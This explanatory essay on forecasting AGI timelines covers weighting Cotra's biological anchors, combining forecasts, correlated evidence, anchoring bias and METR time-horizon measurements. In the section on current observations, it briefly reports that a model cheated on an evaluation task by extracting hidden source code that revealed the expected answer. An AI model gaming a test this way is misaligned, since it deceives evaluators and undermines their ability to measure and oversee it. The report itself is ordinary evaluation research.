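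The fallacy overlooks that rejecting a forecast still leaves the critic needing another estimate. If a critic had proved in 2020 that Cotra's model was worthless, her 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 would have lost its support, but something would have had to replace it. Laplace's rule, applied to 64 years of failure and the 11 years to come, gives 14.5%. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the estimate is 3%. Discarding the model could therefore have raised or lowered the estimated chance of an early date. A critic who put that chance near zero would have been relying on a strong belief that AGI was far away, and would have needed to justify it.

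Doubt about a method should move a forecaster towards the date she would predict without it, whether that date is earlier or later. Two people can therefore accept the same criticism of the anchors and correctly move their forecasts in opposite directions.

Doubt can also move a forecast earlier or later when the forecaster knows what mistake she is likely to make. Yudkowsky moves his own dates slightly later because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. He bases this correction on his past errors, and it doesn't depend on maximum entropy. A forecaster who realises that she has left out a necessary step, such as collecting training data, should also move her dates later. If she has assumed that nobody will find better algorithms, she should move them earlier.

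The possibility of being wrong does not by itself tell a forecaster which way or how far to move her forecast. Yudkowsky points out that the question "What if you're wrong?" sounds just as forceful after she has corrected her view as it did before. If it were a reason to add ten years, it would be a reason to add ten more after that, and she could never stop.

When errors in both directions are equally likely, a forecaster should keep her median and widen the spread around it. The effect is easiest to see on a ratio scale, where taking twice as long as expected is as likely as taking half as long. A bell-shaped distribution on this scale with a median wait of 32 years and a 10% chance of AGI within 11 years roughly matches Cotra's forecast. If the forecaster decides that her typical error is 50% larger, the chance of AGI within 11 years rises to 20%, and the chance of waiting more than 80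 years rises from 14% to 23%. For someone who expects AGI in the 2050s, greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to take the next decade more seriously.

The effect is different for someone whose median is only three years away. AGI cannot arrive before today, so the spread has little room to widen on the early side. With the median fixed, going from the narrower to the wider of the same two spreads raises the chance that AGI will take more than ten years from 7% to 17%, and the average wait from about 4 years to 6.5. Humbali was partly right about forecasts this short, because someone who is too confident in one should give more weight to a long wait, even if she has no reason to change her median.

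## How to combine a weak anchor with wide uncertainty

A forecaster with a wide background distribution still has to decide how far a rough biological figure should move it. The standard statistical rule is to weight each source of information by its precision. Ten years before he defended Cotra, Karnofsky relied on this rule in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was arguing against people who chose charities by multiplying several guesses together and taking the result at face value.

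His simplest example comes from review sites. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. To account for this, BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers, in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Under that rule, three perfect reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

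Estimates of a charity's value and of the compute AGI requires have no count of reviews. Karnofsky used the likely size of the estimate's error instead, and asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics. If the background distribution and the error are both bell-shaped, the forecaster should average the two central values, weighting each by one divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation).

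### Weighting the anchor by its precision

This example uses invented numbers, all in orders of magnitude. A forecaster's background distribution for the compute AGI requires has a mean of 36, meaning 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, and a standard deviation of 6. She then learns of a biological anchor at 31. She trusts it very little and gives its error a standard deviation of 12, so she believes there is only about a two-in-three chance that it is within 12 orders of magnitude of the truth.

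weight on the anchor = (1/144) ÷ (1/36 + 1/144) = 0.2

new mean = 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 31 = 35

new variance = 1 ÷ (1/36 + 1/144) = 28.8, a standard deviation of 5.37

Her estimate falls by one order of magnitude, a fifth of the distance to the anchor. Her variance also falls by a fifth, from 36 to 28.8. The two fractions are always equal under this rule, so the weight on an anchor is the share of her variance that it removes, whatever the anchor's value. If the anchor had equaled her original mean of 36, her mean would not have moved, but her variance would have fallen by the same amount.

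The anchor's weight shrinks as its likely error grows. An error of 24 orders of magnitude gives it a weight of about 6%, and an error of 120 gives it 0.25%. The weight reaches zero only if the error is infinite, so anyone who claims that the anchor is no evidence at all is claiming that its likely error is larger than any number of orders of magnitude.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that ignorance of a single factor can invalidate a forecast, which is partly right. Suppose the anchor's error comes from three independent sources, with standard deviations of 2 for the brain's computing speed, 6 for the amount of training and 10 for the difference between evolved and engineered designs. The total standard deviation is the square root of 4 + 36 + 100, or about 12. If the forecaster had no idea at all about one of these sources, the total would be infinite and the anchor would get zero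 weight. Any finite uncertainty reduces the weight but leaves it above zero. The largest source contributes most of the total, so halving the uncertainty about the brain's speed would hardly change it.

Karnofsky also warned against the opposite mistake of taking a rough estimate more or less literally because one's background distribution is vague. That works only if the background distribution is far vaguer than the estimate. If an anchor's error has a standard deviation of 12 orders of magnitude, the background distribution would need a standard deviation of about 52 for the anchor to deserve 95% of the weight.

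### From compute to dates

To turn the required compute into a date, the forecaster needs to know how much effective compute developers have. She starts from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and multiplies it by 10.7 for each year since, the measured growth rate that Alexander took from Crox's review. This gives about 10^29.2 effective FLOP by 2026.

She also knows that AGI has not arrived. If developers would have built it as soon as they had enough compute, the requirement must be above 10^29.2. She therefore removes the probability below that level, 14% of her distribution, and scales up the rest to total 100%. This raises her median from 35 to 35.9. In this example, the absence of AGI so far is about as informative as the anchor and moves her estimate in the opposite direction, almost back to 36.

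The median is now 6.8 orders of magnitude above what developers have. Growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year would close that gap in 6.6 years. Without the anchor, the same steps give 7.6 years. The table also shows the results if growth slowed in 2026 to 3.6 times a year, the rate Cotra and Davidson had expected.

| Growth in effective compute from 2026 | Anchor | Median wait | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance of waiting more than 15 years |
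|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 times a year | Ignored | 7.6 years | 30% | 9% |
| 10.7 times a year | Used | 6.6 years | 36% | 4% |
| 3.6 times a year | Ignored | 14.0 years | 14% | 46% |
| 3.6 times a year | Used | 12.2 years | 17% | 37% |

In this example, using the anchor brings the median forward by one to two years, while the choice of growth rate moves it by about six. The anchor has a larger effect on unlikely outcomes than on the median. With fast growth, it halves the chance of waiting more than 15 years.

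Removing everything below 10^29.2 FLOP is too strict if developers need time to learn how to use new hardware. If they need two years, the forecaster can rule out only what was affordable in 2024, about 10^27.1 FLOP, and must add two years to every arrival date. The median waits lengthen to 8.1 years with the anchor and 9.1 without it, so the anchor still makes a difference of one year.

### When the anchor matters more than growth

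These results depend on the inputs, and some reasonable changes reverse the conclusion. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.03, which makes any wait 1.85 times as long. Ignoring the anchor makes the wait only 1.15 times as long. With everything else unchanged, the two changes would matter equally only if the anchor's error fell from 12 orders of magnitude to about 4.3. Few people on either side of the dispute would claim that much precision for an estimate based on the brain.

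The comparison also changes if the forecaster knows more about growth. If she were sure that growth would stay between about 7.8 and 10.7 times a year, her remaining uncertainty would matter no more than the anchor does. Nobody can be that sure yet, because estimates of algorithmic progress alone range from no gain to a factor of 50 or more.

If effective compute stopped growing immediately, then under this simple model, AGI would have no chance of arriving, with or without the anchor. If compute instead grew 10.7-fold a year for seven more years and then stopped for good at about 10^36.4 FLOP, the forecaster would give AGI a 54% chance of ever arriving with the anchor and a 46% chance without it. Her median wait would be 6.6 years with the anchor and infinite without it, because the chance of arrival would then be below 50%.

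That jump looks dramatic because the probability crosses the halfway mark, but it has changed by only eight percentage points. The possibility of a halt still matters more than the anchor here, since it lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives from near certainty to about half. The example shows that when growth has a ceiling, reporting only a median may greatly exaggerate or conceal the effect of weak evidence.

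### Doubt about relevance

An error of 12 describes an anchor that is only loosely connected to the requirement. A forecaster may instead doubt that the anchor is connected to it at all. She can represent this doubt by giving the anchor a probability *p* of being relevant. Her forecast is then a mixture, with weight *p* on the distribution she would hold after using the anchor and 1 − *p* on her background distribution.

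In the example, setting *p* to one half gives a median wait of 7.0 years, between 6.6 years with the anchor and 7.6 without it. For an anchor this weak, it makes little difference whether she expresses her doubts through *p* or through a larger error.

The difference matters more for an anchor that would be precise if it were relevant. Suppose its error is 3, so that it deserves a weight of 80% if relevant, and *p* is one half. The mean of the mixture is 34. She could reach the same mean by treating the anchor as certainly relevant but giving it a weight of 40%. But before she accounts for the fact that AGI does not yet exist, the mixture gives a 4.6% chance that AGI requires more than 10^44 FLOP, while the single adjustment gives 1.6%. A forecaster who fears that the comparison with biology may be meaningless should use the mixture, because it keeps more probability on extreme values.

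The anchor's value can also change how relevant she thinks it is. Suppose an irrelevant calculation could have produced any figure from 10^10 to 10^60, with equal probability for each order of magnitude. A relevant one with an error of 3 should land reasonably near her background mean of 36. A figure of 31 is then about 2.3 times as probable if the anchor is relevant, so *p* rises from 50% to 69%. A figure of 50 would have lowered *p* to 25%.

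This avoids a problem with the simple rule, which lets the most absurd estimates move the forecaster furthest. With a fixed weight of 20%, an anchor at 10^81 FLOP would raise her mean from 36 to 45. GiveWell dealt with absurd claims by assuming that the error grows with the claim. In Karnofsky's example, a person's background distribution for the value of an action has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Somebody then claims that an action has a value of X, with an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

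In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards their prior, but objected that bell-shaped distributions are wrong for such extreme cases. His objection applies to AGI too, because a bell curve over the compute AGI requires cannot include the possibility that no amount is enough.

### Averaging opinions is not updating on evidence

Forecasters also use weighted averages to merge several people's probabilities into one, and it is easy to confuse this with what the anchor example does. Suppose one model gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 60%. The forecaster puts a weight of 0.2 on the model that gives 1%. A linear average of the probabilities is

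0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 60% = 48%

She could instead average the logarithms of the odds, which are 1 to 99 and 3 to 2. This is the same as multiplying the odds after raising each to the power of its weight:

(1/99)^0.2 × (3/2)^0.8 = 0.55, or a probability of 36%

The log-odds average is lower because it responds strongly to probabilities near zero. If the pessimistic model had given 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear average would still have been 48%, but the log-odds average would have fallen to 18%.

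*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear average when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, as in the relevance mixture above. It also points out that log-odds averages may not sum to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three possible outcomes, and each gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The log-odds average gives every outcome 32.5%, so a forecaster who combined forecasts for three time periods this way would leave about 3% of the probability unassigned.

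Commenters on the essay disagreed. One imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The linear average is about 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets seem well worth buying. Others said that log-odds averages and medians had been more accurate than linear averages on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. That is useful evidence about how to combine many people's forecasts on similar questions, but it is less relevant to choosing between two incompatible models of AI progress, where a very low probability may come from a false assumption.

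An update can combine independent evidence, which neither kind of average can do. In another of the essay's examples, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end at 25%. Any average of their answers is 25%. But each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 against the proposition, so someone who learns what both know should multiply the ratios and end at 10%. The right answer also depends on where the experts started. If they had started at 10% and each risen to 25%, it would have been 50%.

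If the forecaster in the main example treated the anchor as a rival opinion, she would average it with her own view, mixing 80% of her background distribution with 20% of a bell curve centred on 31 with a standard deviation of 12. Her mean would be 35, the same as if she had updated on the anchor. But her standard deviation would rise from 6 to 7.8, leaving her less certain than before she saw the anchor, whereas updating would lower it to 5.4. The chance that AGI requires more than 10^50 FLOP was 1.0% before she saw the anchor. Updating lowers it to 0.3%, and averaging raises it to 1.9%.

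*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the linear average as the usual way to merge whole distributions, but finds that it gives little flexibility in how widely the result spreads its probability. Averaging makes sense if the forecaster thinks either her background distribution or the anchor's is right. If she thinks the anchor is a poor measurement of the quantity she is estimating, she should update her background distribution on it instead.

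In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found that equally weighted averages of forecasts are very hard to beat. In a large forecasting competition, one such average came third for yearly data. Methods that calculate the best weights often lose their theoretical advantage because of mistakes in estimating those weights from past forecast errors.

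This is a good reason not to worry about whether the anchor deserves 18% or 22%, but it does little to justify 50%, which would imply that the anchor is as accurate as everything else the forecaster knows. The review also found that adding inaccurate forecasts can make an average worse. And researchers could check hundreds or thousands of results in the competitions, but they have not yet been able to check any forecast of AGI's compute requirement.

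### Why several anchors are not several independent witnesses

Rough agreement among Cotra's six anchors would be much stronger evidence than a single calculation if their errors were independent. Karnofsky made this point in 2011, writing that he gave more weight to conclusions supported by several lines of analysis, "as unrelated to one another as possible".

All of Cotra's six anchors except evolution use the same estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the true figure were a hundred times lower, her medians for the lifetime and genome anchors would fall by two orders of magnitude, and those for the three horizon anchors would fall by 3.6 orders of magnitude. The three horizon anchors also share a model size and a formula for training data. All six anchors rest on the assumption that a biological quantity indicates how much computing power AI developers need.

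A formula shows how much this matters. If *n* estimates each have a variance of *s*² and every pair has a correlation of *r*, then

variance of their average = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Combining five independent anchors (*r* = 0) reduces the variance to 20% of a single anchor's. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 84%, so the five anchors are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind would barely help, because no number of them could reduce the variance below 80%.

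The next table applies this to the earlier example, assuming that each anchor has an error of 12, the anchors average 31, and growth is 10.7 times a year.

| What the forecaster uses | Error of the average | Weight | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 12 | 20% | 6.6 years |
| Five anchors with a correlation of 0.8 | 11 | 23% | 6.4 years |
| Five anchors, wrongly treated as independent | 5.4 | 56% | 4.7 years |

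The four extra anchors should bring her date forward by about two months. If she mistook them for independent evidence, she would bring it forward by almost two years. The two-month figure depends on the correlation of 0.8, which is invented like the other inputs. If it were 0.5, 60% of the variance would remain.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found the same for groups of experts. An earlier paper, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence when errors are bell-shaped. A forecaster who cannot estimate the correlation between anchors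 should therefore be wary of becoming much more confident because there are several of them.

Cotra did not make this mistake. Her weights produce a linear average of competing hypotheses, so adding an anchor did not automatically narrow the forecast. A reader who took the closeness of the resulting dates as confirmation would be making the mistake.

The anchor may also overlap with the forecaster's background distribution, for example if she had already taken a figure like Moravec's into account. Wang and colleagues trace a method for weighting correlated forecasts to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. In the example, the method reduces the anchor's weight from 20% to 12.5% if the errors in the anchor and the background have a correlation of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, the weight is zero because the anchor is only a noisier version of what the forecaster already believed.

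### The critic's reply that the error is also a guess

A critic can fairly object that nobody measured the error of 12. If the forecaster made it up, the 20% weight calculated from it seems made up too. The same objection applies to the standard deviation of her background distribution.

Karnofsky had some sympathy with this. He thought people usually could not put reasonable numbers on their prior or on an estimate's error, and that a rough formula could be less accurate than intuition because it left out most of what they knew. David Barry, a commenter on the essay, showed how much the width of a prior can matter. He took a published estimate that a health charity could save a life for about $100 and assumed this was among the best 5% of results. The typical cost of saving a life would then be about $260 if charities differed by little more than a factor of ten, and about $4,500 if they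 differed by a factor of ten thousand.

The best response is to try other guesses. Each cell in the table gives the weight on an anchor at 31 and how much earlier that weight makes the median date, assuming growth of 10.7 times a year and no AGI so far.

| Anchor's error | Background standard deviation of 3 | Background standard deviation of 6 | Background standard deviation of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
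| 3 | 50%, 2.4 years | 80%, 4.3 years | 94%, 8.0 years |
| 6 | 20%, 1.0 years | 50%, 2.6 years | 80%, 6.1 years |
| 12 | 6%, 0.3 years | 20%, 1.0 years | 50%, 3.4 years |
| 24 | 1.5%, 0.1 years | 6%, 0.3 years | 20%, 1.3 years |

The critic is right that the inputs matter a great deal, since the effect ranges from about a month to eight years. The weight depends only on the ratio between the two uncertainties, so people who disagree about the anchor may really disagree about how much they knew beforehand. But the conclusion about growth is fairly stable. The slower growth rate multiplies the wait by 1.85, and ignoring the anchor multiplies it by more than that in only three of the twelve cells, all of which combine an anchor error of 6 or less with a background uncertainty at least twice as wide.

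A forecaster who discards the anchor is still guessing its error, because discarding it amounts to assuming an infinite error. In the middle column, if the true error is 6, a forecaster who assumed an error of 12 would have a median 1.6 years too late, and one who discarded the anchor would have a median 2.6 years too late. If the true error is 24, the first forecaster's median would be 0.7 years too early and the second's 0.3 years too late. Discarding the anchor does better in that case, though neither mistake is large compared with a wait of about seven years.

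Suppose instead that she is unsure how large the error is and considers 6 and 24 equally likely. An anchor only five orders of magnitude from her background mean is about 2.5 times as probable if the error is 6 as it is if the error is 24, so seeing one should raise her probability that the error is 6 from 50% to 71%. Her average weight on the anchor would then be about 37%, higher than if she were sure that the error was 12. She would give the anchor less weight if she also allowed for errors much larger than 24 or for the anchor being irrelevant.

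Yudkowsky's advice is compatible with this exercise. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he tells people to look for a model that makes narrower predictions and, if they cannot find one, to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty. He adds that they should remember that the distribution reflects their own ignorance and not object when somebody who knows more is more confident. A forecaster with good independent reasons to put the requirement within three orders of magnitude would be in the left-hand column, where an anchor with an error of 12 orders of magnitude moves the date by less than four months.

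## When weak evidence can reasonably be left out

A computing-power estimate that moves a forecast by a few months is still evidence, but a forecaster may have good reasons to leave it out. It may be redundant, adding almost nothing to what she already knows, or harmful, because having the number in mind makes her reasoning worse. Judging redundancy requires evidence about what forecasters can now observe in AI systems, while judging harm requires evidence about how people respond to numbers.

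### A recipe and a thermometer

Suppose a baker follows a recipe that gives 40 minutes for a loaf. She treats this as a rough guide, because her oven may run hot and her loaf may be small. After 25 minutes she puts a thermometer in the loaf. It reads 70°C, and the temperature is rising by two degrees a minute. If she knows that the bread is done at 95°C, she can expect to wait another 12 or 13 minutes. She can now ignore the recipe's time, because a hot oven or a small loaf would already have affected the thermometer reading.

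Now suppose she doesn't know the finishing temperature and thinks it could be anything from 80°C to 98°C, so she expects to wait between 5 and 14 minutes. The recipe implies 15 minutes, which is a reason to favour the top of her range. The recipe is useful again because it is evidence about the finishing temperature, which the thermometer cannot measure.

Even without screening off a rough clue, precise evidence can leave it with so little weight that a forecaster could reasonably skip it.

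### What forecasters can now observe

In 2020 Cotra had few direct measurements of how close AI systems were to doing a person's work. The best-known measure now is METR's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The later figure is very uncertain. METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours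 was the most the tasks could reliably measure. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In an earlier informal poll,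 about ten METR staff gave an average 29% chance that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar trend. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index and the time horizon both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

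Such work does seem to be harder for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None reached the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

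Naam argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI systems can do outside tests. By his calculation, systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from the capability index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The systems are still improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. In a breakdown by task type, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

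### The missing finishing temperature

These measurements make forecasters much less dependent on comparisons with the brain. Cotra needed a biological figure partly because nobody could yet observe how capable systems trained with a given amount of compute would be at large scale. Developers have since built systems that show this. But nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any horizon would.

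The table shows how much this matters. It starts from a horizon of 40 hours in late 2026 and treats a working year as 2,000 hours. The seven-month doubling time is METR's original estimate.

| Horizon that would amount to AGI | Wait if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| One working year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
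| A century of work | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |

If real ability lags test results by a constant factor of 33, as Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest, the horizon has to double about five more times. That adds 1.5 years in the middle column and 2.9 years in the last. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would add more time.

An anchor could in principle help to locate the finishing line, as the recipe did. By the simple calculation used earlier, developers had about 10^29.2 effective FLOP in 2026, and this was growing 10.7-fold a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, effective compute would reach Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP when AI systems could do tasks that take a person about one working year, and her medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP when they could do tasks that take nearly 3,000 working years. Forecasters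 who disagree about whether the line is at tasks of a month or a century learn very little from a range this wide.

Current forecasters mostly take their evidence from AI itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, said it watches time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a training script. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

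People who have studied such evidence carefully do not even roughly agree about when AGI will arrive, which suggests that it doesn't make all other evidence redundant. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* said the rapid growth suggested a median of three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that condition an 80% chance, so its chance of AGI by 2050 was only about 40%. Part of the difference comes from the panel's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

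The spread shows that direct evidence has not settled the date, but it doesn't follow that an anchor based on the brain can settle it. Every date in the table falls before 2035, so a panel member who expects AGI in 2050 must think that progress will slow sharply or that the tests measure the wrong thing. Someone who distrusts the tests would still rely on them if she used an anchor, because converting it into a date requires the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers measure by tracking how much compute a system needs to reach a given test score.

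Witkin makes such a case against the tests in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's tasks are contrived, that its sample of human participants is small and biased, and that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many workers. If he is right, forecasters are far more uncertain than the table suggests, and an anchor deserves correspondingly more weight. Naam's criticism leaves them less uncertain because he replaces the test results with measurements of real work.

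### Compute without the brain

Compute still affects these forecasts through the rate of progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' spending on compute. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that growth had not slowed by November. A forecaster can follow this argument without a view on how much computation a brain performs.

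A METR investigation of Anthropic makes the role of compute harder to judge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI's help with research. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in an analysis Naam mentions, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

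METR's finding is consistent with training compute still mattering. Compute could have kept growing at its old rate and producing steady progress, while AI assistance added more. The assistants also run on compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

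### How strongly an irrelevant number pulls

Yudkowsky complains that attention to a biological figure makes people "stupider." In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he compares Moravec to someone who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the visibility is better there. The complaint would matter even if the figure held a little information, because a weak clue can make a forecast worse if forecasters give too much weight to whatever they can calculate.

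The classic experiment is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. That 20-point gap is about 36% of the 55-point difference on the wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

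Later studies confirm the anchoring effect most clearly when the number seems relevant. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples. All four effects appeared, and they were larger than in the original study. But the numbers were true limits, so a sensible person might well have used them. For example, some participants learned that New York was more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, and others that it was less than 6,000. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) asked people to value a bottle of wine after seeing a plainly random price, and found no reliable effect in a large sample.

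This pattern is a problem for users of biological anchors, because an estimate based on neuroscience looks much more relevant than a random price. Expertise may not protect them either. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked estate agents to value a real house using information packs that were given different asking prices. By Kahneman's later calculation, the agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference in asking prices, compared with 48% for business students. The agents insisted that the asking price had not influenced them.

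These figures make it possible to estimate when a forecaster would do better to avoid a number. Suppose it deserves a weight of *w*, but she will give it a weight of *p* if she sees it. Ignoring it leaves her wrong by *w* times the distance between the number and her background estimate. Looking at it leaves her wrong by *p* − *w* times that distance. When *p* is the larger, ignoring the number is therefore better if

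*w* < *p* ÷ 2

The dividing line is a weight of 18% for a pull of 36%, and about 20% for the estate agents' pull of 41%. The anchor in the main example deserves a weight of 20%, which is almost exactly on the second line. An anchor with an error of 24 orders of magnitude deserves a weight of only 6%, which is well below either line, so the forecaster would be closer to the truth if she had never seen it.

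Nobody seems to have measured *p* for forecasters who read about biological anchors. The laboratory figures come from people answering in their heads, usually on subjects they knew little about. A forecaster who first writes down her background distribution and then calculates the adjustment can keep the weight she thinks is right, although the estimate may still influence the inputs she chooses. The limited evidence about Cotra's readers is mixed. Karnofsky said her work had lengthened his own timelines and may have shortened other people's, which suggests that it did not simply pull everyone to 2050.

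### How irrelevant details weaken good evidence

A number can also do harm by distracting from better evidence. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley asked people to predict things about individuals from brief descriptions. Some saw only facts that people considered good clues to the answer, while others saw the same facts mixed with details that people considered useless. The second group made less extreme predictions, as if the useless details had weakened the good clues.

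The shop example from the beginning shows how this can happen. The lights, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raised the customer's estimate from 25% to 50%, and the bicycle, with a ratio of 1.1, should raise it to about 52%. If she averages the two ratios instead of multiplying them, she gets a ratio of about 2 and an estimate of 41%, so the bicycle lowers her estimate even though it is weak evidence that the shop is open.

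A forecaster who has good evidence from current AI systems could make the same mistake after reading a long discussion of nematodes and synapses. Having to defend her forecast might make it worse. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) found that useless information affected people more when they expected to justify their answers. In a later experiment with Jennifer Lerner, they told some participants that part of the information might be irrelevant. The warning removed the effect among people who expected to justify their answers, but not among the rest. Caveats in a long report may therefore help only some readers, which is still a less pessimistic view than Yudkowsky's.

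### The case for doing the sum anyway

Unaided intuition also has a poor record. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared expert judgement with simple formulas. A University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. Even formulas with random weights averaged 0.39, as long as each weight had the right sign.

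Dawes's results suggest that a forecaster who cannot say exactly how much an anchor should count may do well enough with a rough weight, as long as she knows that a higher estimate of the brain's computing power points to a later date. But his formulas worked because people had already chosen sensible things to measure, and Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computing power is the wrong thing to measure. Dawes could also check his formulas against the results of many students. AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can check in advance that a formula predicts it better than intuition does.

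A written calculation also lets other people find mistakes in it. Crox could replace Cotra's and Davidson's rate of algorithmic progress with a measured one because it was a separate, stated input. If they had offered 2050 only as a gut feeling, he would have had no input to correct. Outsiders cannot check inputs that are kept secret, as some are for Anthropic's recent progress. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

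This defence is limited because an explicit model, though easier to correct than an intuition, helps only if somebody corrects it. Hobbhahn took about two years to point out the weak input, and Crox took about five to measure the error. In the meantime, people could have made decisions based on the uncorrected date.

### Karnofsky's answer on having too little evidence

One reader of Karnofsky's reply thought the dispute was about how much evidence a forecaster needs before stating any number. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky believes Cotra didn't have enough. The reader also asked what Cotra's report was supposed to achieve.

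Karnofsky answered that the biological anchors framework was a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete, for people who find a bound based on biology helpful. He did not think he had an estimate from any other framework good enough to justify ignoring the anchors, but he didn't think it was "wild" to believe that someone else might. In his view, whether a forecaster can leave the anchors out depends on how they compare with that forecaster's alternatives, so no fixed amount of evidence is enough for everyone.

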